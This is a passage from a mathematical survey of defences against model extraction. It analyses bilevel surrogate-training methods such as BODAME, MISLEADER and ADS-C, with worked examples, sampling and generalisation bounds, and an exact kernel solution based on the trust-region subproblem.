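Let the surrogate equal $f(x)+C$ on $[c,d]$ and $f(x)$ everywhere else, for some large number $C$. Honest users get the true model's answers, so the fidelity loss is zero. The function $f+C$ is as smooth as $f$, so it is one of the attacker's possible clones, and the attacker can fit the surrogate's answers perfectly. As in Theorem 1, every best-fit clone then equals $f+C$ on all of $[c,d]$. In particular, $h(c)=f(c)+C$.

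Now move left from $c$ to an honest user's input $x$. The clone can fall by at most $L(c-x)$ over that distance, and the true model can rise by at most the same amount:

$$h(x)\ge f(c)+C-L(c-x),\qquad f(x)\le f(c)+L(c-x).$$

Subtracting gives

$$h(x)-f(x)\ge C-2L(c-x).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x=a$. Once $C$ exceeds $2L(c-a)$, the damage is at least $(C-2L(c-a))^2$, which grows without limit as $C$ does.

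For example, let $L=1$ and $C=10$, with honest users' inputs in $[0,1]$ and the attacker's queries in $[2,3]$. The clone is too high by at least 6 at $x=0$ and by at least 8 at $x=1$, so the damage is at least 36. If honest users' inputs are spread evenly, the damage is at least 49.3. It can be this low only if the clone turns back towards the true model as steeply as the limit allows. If the true model is $f(x)=x$ and the attacker extends the fitted line $x+10$, the damage is 100.

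Without the Lipschitz limit on the clone, its answers on $[2,3]$ would not constrain its answers on $[0,1]$. The defence works because the attacker must extrapolate, and the limit forces some of the error to carry over. A large $L$ weakens the guarantee. With $L=3$ in the same example, the bound at $x=0$ is $10-12=-2$, which guarantees nothing.

The damage is also unlimited only if the answers can be arbitrarily large. A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error in any one probability is at most 1. The theorem shows that the fidelity constraint does not restrict the defender in this case, but the range of possible answers still may.

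Finally, separate supports are not sufficient. The surrogate must also be free to behave differently on the two intervals, in a way that the attacker's models cannot imitate everywhere. If the surrogate had to be $L$-Lipschitz, it would be one of the attacker's possible clones and would fit its own answers perfectly. An attacker who trained that clone would suffer damage of at most $\varepsilon$, wherever the queries came from. The defender could then cause more damage only if the attacker chose a worse clone that fit the answers equally well.

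### How unusual the attacker's queries are

Many attackers will cover some honest inputs and miss others. Suppose the clone copies the surrogate exactly on the inputs the attacker covers, a share $\delta$ of honest traffic falls outside them, and the loss is at most 1. The covered inputs contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the damage and the others at most $\delta$, so the total is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 5 per cent of traffic uncovered ($\delta = 0.05$), the damage cannot exceed 0.07.

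The surrogate in the proof of Theorem 2 gives honest answers to honest inputs and wrong answers to the attacker's inputs. To build it, the defender must tell the two kinds of input apart, as a detector of suspicious queries does. Research on detection therefore gives some idea of how often a defender could use this strategy.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, studied Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries an image classifier with photographs from an unrelated collection. Their attacker sent 100,000 general photographs to several specialised classifiers. The clone of a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8 per cent accuracy, against 98.1 per cent for the original, but the clone of an eye-disease classifier reached only 53.5 per cent, against 71.1. An attacker with unrelated photographs can therefore do well against an undefended model. The provider has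 considerable room to defend it, however, because a detector recognised up to 99 per cent of the attacker's queries. When Atli and colleagues gave the attacker images from the original model's own distribution, the attack could become more effective and their detector no longer applied.

Mori and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. When honest users sent the digits 0, 1 and 2 and the attacker sent 7, 8 and 9, their defence reduced the clone's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. They conclude that the defence works well when the distribution of honest users' queries differs substantially from the attacker's.

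Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, give a reason to expect such differences. They argue that an attacker with plenty of data from the original model's distribution could train a comparable model without extraction, so the attackers who do extract are the ones who lack such data. Their defence scores each account by how far its recent queries depart from the training data, and returns random labels to accounts it classifies as malicious.

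This argument is weaker when inputs are easy to collect but correct answers are hard to get. A rival lender may have thousands of real applications without knowing who would repay, and anyone can collect realistic prompts for a language model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested detectors on several attacks against language models. Two detectors detected an attack that generates its own prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but they could barely tell ordinary traffic from prompts drawn from a fixed pool. Theorem 1's assumption about the supports is the more realistic of the two for an attacker who uses such a pool.

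### A defence that does not assume unusual queries

Cheng and colleagues object that many defences work only if the attacker's queries look different from honest users', and they designed MISLEADER to avoid that assumption. If MISLEADER works against attackers whose queries look like honest users', one of Theorem 1's other assumptions must fail.

Write $D(u,v)$ for the average loss between the answers of two models $u$ and $v$. Their starting point is the bilevel problem

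$$\min_\theta\; D(f,g_\theta)-\lambda D(f,h_{w^*(\theta)})\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w D(g_\theta,h_w).$$

BODAME sets a limit on the surrogate's error, whereas this objective weighs that error against the damage to the clone. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of error for honest users that the defender will accept in return for one unit of damage.

If the clone can copy the surrogate exactly and both terms average over the same inputs, the clone's error equals the surrogate's, and the objective becomes $(1-\lambda)D(f,g_\theta)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best surrogate is the true model and there is no defence. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best surrogate is as wrong as possible, and the service is useless to everyone. In the one-slope example, the objective is $(1-\lambda)(\theta-2)^2$, so the defender chooses $\theta=2$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and a slope as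 far from 2 as the parameter range allows when it is above 1.

To obtain a problem that they can train, Cheng and colleagues replace the true model by the surrogate in the attacker's term:

$$\min_\theta\max_w\; D(f,g_\theta)-\lambda D(g_\theta,h_w).$$

The attacker now trains the clone to match the surrogate, while the defender trains the surrogate to stay close to the true model and be hard for the clone to match. If the clone can copy every surrogate exactly, the second term is always zero, and the defender's best choice is the true model for every positive $\lambda$. This objective therefore rewards the defender only for answers that the clone fails to learn.

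Exchanging the two models in this way is reasonable when the surrogate is close to the true model. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which two classifiers name different classes. The clone can disagree with the true model only where it disagrees with the surrogate or the surrogate disagrees with the true model. Hence, on honest users' inputs,

$$D(f,h)\le D(f,g)+D(g,h).$$

By the same reasoning, $D(f,h)$ and $D(g,h)$ differ by at most $D(f,g)$. If a surrogate changes the class of 2 per cent of inputs, the damage and the clone's failure to match the surrogate differ by at most two percentage points. The hard-to-fit but harmless surrogate in the previous section's example was also the least faithful of the six.

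The training algorithm alternates between updating the clone and updating the surrogate. The clone first takes gradient steps towards the surrogate's current answers. The surrogate then takes steps that bring it closer to the true model and further from the clone. The defender does not know what the attacker will send, so it uses altered versions of the training images in place of the attacker's queries. After training, the provider serves an ensemble that combines the answers of several surrogates with different architectures. Cheng and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that comes from training on a finite sample.

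### What the experiments test

Cheng and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with attackers who receive either soft labels (the probabilities of all ten classes) or hard labels (only the most probable class). Ullah and Khojasteh used the same images to test ADS-C, a classifier version of antidistillation sampling, which is a 2025 defence for language models. The table gives the clones' accuracy in both sets of tests.

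| Defence | Attacker's queries | Answers received | Clone's accuracy without defence | Clone's accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISLEADER | 20 million synthetic images | Soft labels | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| MISLEADER | 8 million synthetic images | Hard labels | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| ADS-C | 50,000 training images | Soft labels | 81.44% | 51.80% |
| ADS-C | 50,000 training images | Hard labels | 81.55% | 81.55% |

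Cheng and colleagues also tried Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, and the clone's accuracy fell from 85.39 to 54.85 per cent.

MISLEADER clearly harms these clones, but the tests differ from the setting of Theorem 1 in several ways. The attackers query with synthetic images or images from a substitute dataset, so their queries differ from honest users'. The surrogate is an ensemble of different architectures, which a single network may be unable to imitate exactly. The attackers also train for a limited time on a nonconvex loss, so they may not reach the best fit even if their network could express it. Although the defence was not designed around unusual queries, these tests do not show how it performs against ordinary ones.

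In the hard-label setting, the attacker receives only the top class. If the surrogate had never changed that class on the attacker's queries, the attacker would have got the same training data as from the true model. The fall of 13.6 points therefore means that the surrogate changed the top class on many queries. If honest users' labels stayed mostly correct, as the fidelity term encourages, the surrogate must have been wrong more often on synthetic images than on real ones. Part of MISLEADER's effect then comes from the difference between $P$ and $Q$ that Theorem 2 uses.

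The clone trained on soft labels must have failed to reproduce much of what the service got right. Wrong top classes cannot account for most of its larger fall, because a clone trained on hard labels from the same defence still reached 71 per cent.

ADS-C shows that such a failure can occur even when the attacker queries the service with images from the true model's training distribution. For every input, the defence alters the probabilities without changing the top class, so honest users who read only that class lose nothing. If damage and fidelity are both measured by counting wrong top classes, the budget is zero, and Theorem 1 would limit the damage to zero. Yet the clone's agreement with the true model falls from 83 to 52 per cent.

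The queries match and the two losses are the same, so the assumption that fails is exact copying. The true model in this test is a network with 56 layers, while the clone has 20 and trains for 50 passes through the data with weight decay, which acts as a mild ridge penalty. Even without a defence, the clone disagrees with the true model on 17 per cent of images. The defence makes this existing error larger, as in the one-slope example with a penalty.

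ADS-C uses a small stand-in for the clone to estimate which wrong classes would mislead it most, and raises their probabilities until one of them almost overtakes the top class. At the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, the same alteration without the safeguard would have changed the class of about 84 per cent of the images that the true model gets right. With the safeguard, those images keep the correct class, but the closest rival has about 95 per cent of its probability, for example 0.39 against 0.41. A clone that copied these probabilities exactly would still choose the correct class every time, but a small error in the fit is enough to reverse the order.

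How long this protection lasts depends on how closely an attacker can fit the surrogate. A larger clone, more queries or longer training would bring the attacker nearer to the conditions of Theorem 1. Ullah and Khojasteh use a smaller network and 50 passes in all their tests, so the results do not separate the effects of the clone's size and its limited training. Their stand-in also has the same architecture as the clone, which favours the defender.

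The defence does harm honest users who need the probabilities. For example, a hospital might use them to decide which cases are uncertain enough to send to a doctor, and a surrogate that makes most cases look uncertain would defeat that purpose. If $l_c$ measured the change in all the probabilities, the surrogate would need a large fidelity budget, and Theorem 1 would allow correspondingly more damage.

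An attacker can also discard the altered probabilities and keep only the most probable class, which, as Mei and colleagues point out, removes any perturbation that preserves accuracy. Against ADS-C, this restores the clone's accuracy to 81.55 per cent, slightly above the 81.44 per cent that soft labels gave without any defence. The method works regardless of the clone's size or training, because the labels the attacker keeps are the same with and without the defence. An attacker who receives soft labels from MISLEADER could do the same, and the hard-label test suggests that the clone would then reach about 71 per cent instead of 41.

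## From distributions to samples

The expected form of BODAME averages over $P$ and $Q$, but a provider never has either distribution in full. It has logs of past inputs and perhaps some guesses at what an attacker would send. Mori and colleagues therefore replace each average over a distribution with an average over a sample, and call the result empirical batch BODAME:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\theta}\quad & \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} l_o\big(f(x^o_j),h_{w^*(\theta)}(x^o_j)\big)\\
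\text{subject to}\quad & w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_a\big(g_\theta(x^a_i),h_w(x^a_i)\big),\\
& \frac1{m'}\sum_{k=1}^{m'} l_c\big(f(x^c_k),g_\theta(x^c_k)\big)\le\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The $n$ attacker queries $x^a$ follow $P$. The defender separately samples $m$ objective points $x^o$ and $m'$ constraint points $x^c$ from $Q$. In the wine-quality experiments, $n$ was 300, $m$ was 1,000 and $m'$ was 1,500.

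The average over the constraint points estimates how far the surrogate departs from the true model for honest users. With too few points, this average can stay within the budget while most honest users get bad answers. The average over the objective points estimates the damage to the attacker's clone. If there are too few of these, the defender may pick a surrogate that damages the clone at those points and hardly anywhere else.

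The attacker's queries differ from the other two samples because a real attacker also trains on a finite list. The middle line is exact if the defender knows that list. If the defender has only a similar list, the line estimates the clone that the real queries would produce, and the two clones may differ a lot when there are few queries.

### Fitting the samples instead of the users

An example shows how badly the sampled problem can mislead. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, honest users and the attacker both spread their inputs evenly over that range, and the true model always outputs 0. The attacker sends 1,000 evenly spaced queries. For each input, the clone returns the surrogate's output at the nearest query. The defender has 100 constraint points and ten objective points, none of which is a query. The losses are squared, the budget is zero, and the surrogate may return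 any output for any input.

Since $P$ equals $Q$ and the attacker could copy any surrogate, Theorem 1 limits the damage in the expected problem to zero. But each surrogate in the table satisfies the sampled constraint perfectly and reaches a sampled damage of 100. The last column gives the damage to an attacker who sends 1,000 new queries from the same distribution.

| Where the surrogate answers 10 instead of 0 | Honest users' loss, sampled | Honest users' loss, true | Damage, sampled | Damage, true | Damage, new queries |
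|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere except the constraint points | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only at the 1,000 queries | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only at the ten queries nearest the objective points | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

A surrogate that is right only at the constraint points gives almost every honest user a wrong answer. The sampled problem allows such a surrogate because the 100 constraint points and the 1,000 queries share no points. The two sets look to the defender like samples from distributions with separate supports, as in Theorem 2, although the distributions are identical.

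A surrogate that is wrong only at the 1,000 queries does damage only to an attacker who sends exactly those queries. If it is wrong only at the ten queries nearest the objective points, the clone is wrong on only 1 per cent of honest inputs, so the true damage is a hundredth of the sampled damage.

Held-out data, meaning samples not used to choose the surrogate, can expose these failures. New honest inputs would reveal the loss of 100 in the top row and the damage of 1 in the bottom row, but not the failure in the middle row. To detect that failure, the defender has to train another clone on new queries.

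Real surrogates have less freedom than this, but they can fail in the same way. Suppose the surrogate is a quadratic, which has three parameters, and the only constraint points are 1 and 3. The defender can then add any multiple of $(x-1)(x-3)$ without changing the surrogate's value at either point. Adding ten times this expression raises the value at $x=5$ by 80. A third constraint point would remove this freedom.

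The same count applies to the wine surrogate, whose answers depend linearly on 350 parameters. With fewer than 350 constraint points, the defender could always change the parameters without changing any answer at those points. When they solve the problem exactly, Mori and colleagues assume this cannot happen, and their 1,500 points are enough for the assumption to hold. Neural networks often have far more parameters than a defender has constraint points. In the handwritten-digit experiments, Mori and colleagues used 1,957 constraint points and adjusted only the network's final layers, which also limits how much the surrogate can overfit.

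### A constraint that fails half the time

Even with a large sample, a surrogate that only just meets the sampled constraint may violate the true one. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, warn readers to expect slight violations on new data whenever training enforces a constraint on a sample. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, consider smooth problems with a single solution where the constraint restricts the optimum. They show that the sample-based solution meets the true constraint with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows.

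A defence that meets its budget on a sample often exceeds the true budget, because the optimiser uses up the whole sampled budget and a sample average is about as likely to be too low as too high. A defender who wants to do as much damage as possible also has an incentive to use the whole budget. More data makes the violations smaller but no less frequent.

The defender can fix this with a safety margin. Suppose that the surrogate's squared error varies between honest inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,500 constraint points, the standard error of the average is $0.2/\sqrt{1500}$, or about 0.005. To meet a true budget of 0.1 with about 95 per cent probability, the defender should enforce a sampled budget 1.64 standard errors lower, at about 0.0915. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the sample. For large samples, this amounts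 to the same margin, but the defender does not have to estimate the standard deviation. Their proof does not cover problems that contain a follower, so for BODAME the margin is a reasonable guide but not a guarantee.

Cotter and colleagues instead turn the constraint into a penalty, fit the model's parameters on the training sample, and set the penalty's weight on a separate validation sample. Only the weight then depends on the validation sample, so their bound on the violation does not grow with the size of the model. BODAME has one fidelity constraint, so the defender would tune only one weight. BODAME already keeps the objective points apart from the constraint points, but this does not have the same effect, because the defender still fits all the surrogate's parameters to the constraint points.

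The sampled damage also tends to be too high. Suppose two surrogates would each do damage of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. If the defender picks the surrogate with the higher estimate, that estimate is 1.2 in three cases out of four, so it averages 1.1. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (2019) restates the general result for minimisation, in which the sampled optimum is on average too low and rises as the sample grows. For maximisation, it is on average too high and falls as the sample grows. A defender should therefore measure the damage again on new points before relying on it.

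### Tests with new queries

Mori and colleagues trained new clones on new queries, which is the check that would expose the case in the middle row of the table. In the wine experiment, each original query consisted of a wine's eleven measurements plus random noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. On 500 test wines, the surrogate's mean squared error was 1.477, against 1.377 for the true model.

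The increase of 0.1 equals the fidelity budget in these experiments, as one would expect if the surrogate used its whole budget and its changes were unrelated to the true model's errors. This suggests that the surrogate did not badly overfit the constraint points, although a direct test would compare its outputs with the true model's.

In the digit experiment, where the attacker and honest users sent different digits, the surrogate misclassified about 48 of 3,147 test images (98.47 per cent accuracy), and the true model misclassified about 30 (99.05 per cent).

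In both experiments, the new clones did about as badly as the original ones. If the surrogates had only memorised the original queries, the new clones would have done about as well as clones of an undefended model.

The wine test was mild because it only gave the same wines new noise, which left the new queries almost identical to the old ones under the attacker's model. In this experiment, the model rates the similarity of two inputs at distance $d$ as $e^{-0.005d^2}$, where 1 means identical. Between a wine's old and new queries, $d^2$ averages about 0.88, which gives a similarity of 0.996.

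Neither test changed $P$. Each also used a single surrogate, so the repetitions measure how much the clone varies with the queries, but not how much the surrogate would vary if the defender had collected different objective and constraint points.

### A generalisation bound for MISLEADER

A test covers one surrogate, whereas a generalisation bound limits the gap between sampled and true averages for every model in a class at once. Cheng and colleagues derive one for the min-max version of their defence. Write $R(g,h)=D(f,g)-\lambda D(g,h)$ for the quantity that the surrogate minimises and the clone maximises, and $\hat R(g,h)$ for the same quantity averaged over $N$ sampled inputs. They assume that honest users and the attacker have the same distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound is

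$$\Big|\min_g\max_h R(g,h)-\min_g\max_h \hat R(g,h)\Big|\;\le\; 2B\,\mathfrak{R}_N+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Each sampled input gets a random sign, plus or minus. A function's score is the average of its values at the inputs, each multiplied by that input's sign. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all patterns of signs. A class with only one function has complexity zero, because its signed values cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones has complexity one half, because for every pattern of signs, some function is 1 at the plus signs and 0 at the minus signs, and half the signs are plus on average.

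For $B=1$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is $\sqrt{\ln 20/20{,}000}$, or about 0.012. Most of the uncertainty is in the complexity term. Here the class consists of the combined losses of all pairs of surrogate and clone. If large networks can produce any pattern of losses between 0 and 1, the complexity term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, and the bound is useless however small the last term is.

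The last term should also depend on $\lambda$. For a single input, the combined loss can be as high as $B$, when the surrogate is as wrong as possible and the clone matches it, or as low as $-\lambda B$, when the surrogate is right and the clone is as far from it as possible. Replacing one sampled input can therefore change the average by up to $(1+\lambda)B/N$, not $B/N$, so the standard argument gives $(1+\lambda)B$ in place of $B$ in the last term. This matters little in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, who tuned $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1, because the correction raises the term from 0.012 to at most 0.0135. With $\lambda=2$, the term would triple to about 0.037.

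### Why the bilevel version is harder

If $R$ and $\hat R$ differ by at most $\eta$ for every surrogate and clone, then their min-max values also differ by at most $\eta$. For any one surrogate, the maxima of $R$ and $\hat R$ over all clones differ by at most $\eta$, even if different clones attain them. The same bound therefore holds for the minima of these maxima over all surrogates.

In a bilevel problem, it matters which of two nearly equal fits the attacker chooses, because the defender cares about the damage and not the attacker's training loss. Suppose two clones fit a surrogate almost equally well. Over the whole of $P$, clone A has a training loss of 0.100 and clone B has 0.101. On the attacker's sample, A has 0.102 and B has 0.100. Neither loss changes by more than 0.002 and the lowest loss stays at 0.100, but the best fit changes from A to B. If A agrees with the true model on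 honest inputs and B is wrong by 3 on all of them, the damage jumps from 0 to 9. This can happen when the attacker rarely queries the inputs that honest users send, so that a large difference there has little effect on the training loss.

A cautious defender can count only the damage that every nearly optimal clone would suffer. If sampling changes no clone's training loss by more than $\eta$, the best fit on the sample has a true loss within $2\eta$ of the minimum. In the example, $2\eta$ is 0.004, so both clones qualify and the defender should count on no damage. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out another advantage of working with nearly optimal responses, which is that their set usually changes more smoothly with the leader's choice than the set of exactly optimal ones.

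The best fit also moves less if the attacker's loss curves steeply around its minimum. Suppose that the true training loss of a clone with one parameter is $\frac{\mu}{2}(w-2)^2$, and that sampling adds $-0.01w$ to it. The minimum then moves from 2 to $2+0.01/\mu$. With $\mu=1$ it moves by 0.01, but with $\mu=0.001$ it moves by 10. If the damage is $(w-2)^2$, it is 0.0001 in the first case and 100 in the second. A ridge penalty adds curvature, so it limits how far the sample can move the attacker's fit.

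El Khoury, Pauwels and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Theory for Kernel Bilevel Optimization*, use such a penalty to prove a bound for a true bilevel problem. The follower fits a kernel model, a flexible type of function that compares each input with the training inputs, and the penalty has a fixed positive weight. The follower's loss must be convex in the model's predictions, and the losses must be smooth. For leader's choices in a bounded region, the largest gap between the true and the sampled objective is then on average at most

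$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $m$ is the size of the leader's sample, $n$ is the size of the follower's, and $C$ depends on the penalty and the region but not on the samples. The same bound holds for the gradient of the objective. In one of their examples, the follower fits a function whose parameters the leader controls, just as BODAME's attacker does.

With the wine experiment's 1,000 objective points and 300 queries, the expression in brackets is about 0.089. Ten times as many objective points would lower it to 0.068, while ten times as many queries would lower it to 0.050, so the smaller sample matters more. The bound also helps explain the wine test, because if two lists of queries from the same $P$ both give damage close to that for the whole distribution, their damages must be close to each other.

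The result does not cover BODAME's fidelity constraint, because El Khoury and colleagues fix the leader's permitted choices in advance, whereas a BODAME defender learns from a sample which surrogates are faithful enough. The defender would need a margin for that constraint as well. The result also does not cover a defender who is unsure which kind of attacker to expect. *Exploiting the polyhedral geometry of stochastic linear bilevel programming* (2022) treats a simple version of that case, in which both players' problems are linear and the leader knows only a distribution of the follower's costs. Solving the problem for a sample of possible costs gives the right answer in the limit of a large sample.

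When the follower trains a neural network, the loss is nonconvex, and El Khoury and colleagues consider strong guarantees out of reach because nobody can control the follower's solution precisely enough. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the training algorithm instead of the exact solution. They ask how much the algorithm's output changes when one point in the leader's sample changes. If the change is small, the leader's loss on new data must be close to its loss on the sample.

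When both players' losses are nonconvex and the follower takes several steps for each step by the leader, Zhang and colleagues' bound is inversely proportional to the size of the leader's sample but contains the factor $(\sqrt2)^K$, where $K$ is the number of steps the leader takes. After 40 steps this factor exceeds a million. The bound assumes that the follower continues from its previous parameters each time the leader moves. BODAME's simulated attacker instead restarts from the same initial parameters, which is closer to the setup in an earlier analysis by Bao and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bound from that earlier analysis grows more slowly than $K$.

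Zhang and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on 2,000 images, about half of them mislabelled. The leader used 2,000 validation images to set the weight of each training image. With 32 follower steps per leader step, the test error began to rise after about 3,000 leader steps. In a separate comparison with one follower step per leader step, cutting the validation sample to 500 images raised the test error. A defender who trains a surrogate this way could monitor the damage and the fidelity loss on held-out data and stop when either starts to worsen.

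## A kernel case that can be solved exactly

The defender usually has to train a clone to find out how a surrogate affects it. For one kind of attacker, however, an exact formula gives the result of training. Mori and colleagues substitute this formula into the defender's objective, which removes the inner optimisation, and find the best surrogate with a standard matrix calculation.

### The attacker's fit as a formula

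A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The wine experiment used $e^{-0.005d^2}$ for two wines at distance $d$. Kernel regression stores a list of inputs, gives each one a weight, and predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to them. If a model stores two wines with weights 4 and 3, a new wine with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to them gets a score of $4\times0.9+3\times0.5=5.1$.

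The true model has this form, with $M$ stored training inputs and a weight vector $\theta^*$. The surrogate keeps the same inputs and kernel but uses different weights $\theta$, so choosing a surrogate means choosing $M$ numbers. The attacker's clone stores the $n$ queries instead of the training inputs, has weights $w$, and may use a different kernel.

Let the matrix $K_1$ hold the attacker's similarities between pairs of queries, and let $K_2$ hold the defender's similarities between the queries and the surrogate's stored inputs. The clone's answers to the queries are then $K_1w$ and the surrogate's are $K_2\theta$. An attacker who uses kernel ridge regression minimises

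$$\|K_2\theta-K_1w\|^2+\lambda\,w^\top K_1w,$$

where the second term is a ridge penalty on the size of the clone's function. Setting the derivative to zero gives $K_1\big[(K_1+\lambda I)w-K_2\theta\big]=0$, and hence

$$w=(K_1+\lambda I)^{-1}K_2\theta .$$

If $K_1$ is singular, other weights also satisfy the equation, but they give the same clone. With a single query, $K_1$ is 1, so the formula with $\lambda=1$ halves the surrogate's answer. The formula applies when the attacker sums the loss over the queries. If the attacker averages it instead, as in the sampled problem, $n\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$.

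What makes the problem tractable is that $w$ is linear in $\theta$, so doubling the surrogate's weights doubles the clone's.

### One quadratic to maximise and one to limit

The clone's answers at the $m$ objective points are also linear in $\theta$. Write them as $T\theta$, with $T=K_3(K_1+\lambda I)^{-1}K_2$, where $K_3$ holds the attacker's similarities between the objective points and the queries. Let $f_1$ be the true model's answers at the same points. Let $K_4$ hold the defender's similarities between the $m'$ constraint points and the stored inputs. With squared losses, the defender's problem is

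$$\max_\theta\ \frac1m\|T\theta-f_1\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1{m'}\|K_4(\theta-\theta^*)\|^2\le\varepsilon .$$

It is easier to work with the change in the weights, $p=\theta-\theta^*$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\max_p\ d_0+2c^\top p+p^\top Ap\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top Bp\le\varepsilon,$$

with $A=T^\top T/m$, $B=K_4^\top K_4/m'$ and $c=T^\top(T\theta^*-f_1)/m$. The constant $d_0$ is the damage when the defender serves the true model, which comes entirely from the attacker's own errors. The vector $c$ describes how a change in the surrogate combines with those errors, and $A$ describes how much damage the change would do without them.

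The permitted changes form an ellipsoid around the true model, and the damage is a convex function over it. The defender wants to maximise the damage, so this is a nonconvex problem of the kind described in the introduction, where a local maximum may be lower than the global one.

The damage always reaches its maximum at some point on the ellipsoid's surface. Along any line through an interior point, the damage is convex, so it is at least as high at one of the two points where the line leaves the ellipsoid as at the interior point. There is therefore an optimal surrogate that uses the whole fidelity budget.

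### An example with two parameters

Suppose the true model is $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, so its parameters are $(1,1)$. On honest users' inputs, each feature has a mean square of 1 and their product has a mean of 0. Changing the parameters by $(p_1,p_2)$ then causes a fidelity loss of $p_1^2+p_2^2$, and the budget for this loss is 0.25.

The attacker fits a linear model with a ridge penalty of 1. This is kernel ridge regression in which the similarity of two inputs is the sum of the products of their features. Across the attacker's queries, the squares of the first feature sum to 4, those of the second sum to $2/3$, and the products sum to zero. The penalty shrinks the first parameter by a factor of $4/(4+1)=0.8$ and the second by $\tfrac23/(\tfrac23+1)=0.4$. The damage is

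$$\big(0.8(1+p_1)-1\big)^2+\big(0.4(1+p_2)-1\big)^2 .$$

| Change in the surrogate's parameters | Fidelity loss | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.40 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| (−0.42, −0.28) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| (0.42, 0.28) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The best change is about $(-0.42,-0.28)$, which nearly doubles the damage. As in the one-slope example, the surrogate increases errors that the attacker's penalty already causes, and the opposite change would improve the clone. This interaction, the term $2c^\top p$, accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.39 that the defence adds to the damage.

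For very small changes, lowering the second parameter does more damage, because the clone's error in that parameter is three times as large. But the attacker copies changes in the first parameter twice as faithfully, which matters more as the changes grow. The best surrogate uses about 69 per cent of its budget on the first parameter.

This damage function has a single peak, but others have more than one. If the attacker's factors were 0.98 and 0.4, the damage would have a peak of 0.69 at the change $(-0.41,-0.28)$ and another of 0.66 at $(0.38,-0.32)$.

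### Recognising the highest peak

Suppose that for some number $\tau\ge0$, a change $p^*$ on the surface of the ellipsoid satisfies

$$(\tau B-A)\,p^*=c,$$

and that $\tau B-A$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top(\tau B-A)v$ is never negative. For any permitted change $p$, the quantity $\tau(\varepsilon-p^\top Bp)$ is zero or positive, so the damage is at most

$$d_0+\tau\varepsilon+2c^\top p-p^\top(\tau B-A)p .$$

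This bound is concave in $p$, so it is highest where its slope is zero, which is at $p^*$. The bound equals the damage there, so no permitted change can do more damage than $p^*$.

In the example, $A=\operatorname{diag}(0.64,0.16)$ and $B=I$, and the best change has $\tau\approx1.025$. Both diagonal entries of $\tau B-A$ are positive, so the test confirms the maximum. In the variant with two peaks, the test fails at the lower peak because $\tau$ is about 0.909, which is less than the first entry of $A$, 0.960.

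With a single quadratic constraint, a suitable $\tau$ always exists if $B$ is positive definite and the budget is above zero. Adachi and Nakatsukasa's *Eigenvalue-based algorithm and analysis for nonconvex QCQP with one constraint* states that the general problem with several quadratic constraints is NP-hard. Adding linear constraints to the single quadratic one can also make the problem intractable. A defender who also required every answer to an attacker's query to be a possible wine score, between 3 and 9, would add two linear constraints per query and lose the guarantee. Without them, the surrogate may give the attacker impossible scores, which could reveal the defence.

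### From an eigenvalue to a surrogate

This is the trust-region subproblem. It arises in methods that approximate a complicated function by a quadratic and use the approximation only within a certain distance of the current point, called the trust region. Most solvers search for $\tau$ by repeated trial. Mori and colleagues instead adapt an algorithm from *Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem by a Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (Adachi, Iwata and colleagues, 2017) that computes $\tau$ and $p^*$ together.

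Solving a generalised eigenvalue problem means finding a vector that two given matrices send in the same direction, along with the ratio of the two results.

1. Compute $A$, $B$ and $c$ from the kernels, the queries and the defender's samples.
2. Find the largest real $\tau$, with vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$ that are not both zero, for which

$$\begin{pmatrix}B&A\\A&cc^\top/\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}=\tau\begin{pmatrix}0&B\\B&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

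3. Rescale $y_1$ to $p^*=\dfrac{\varepsilon}{c^\top y_2}\,y_1$.
4. Serve the surrogate with weights $\theta^*+p^*$.

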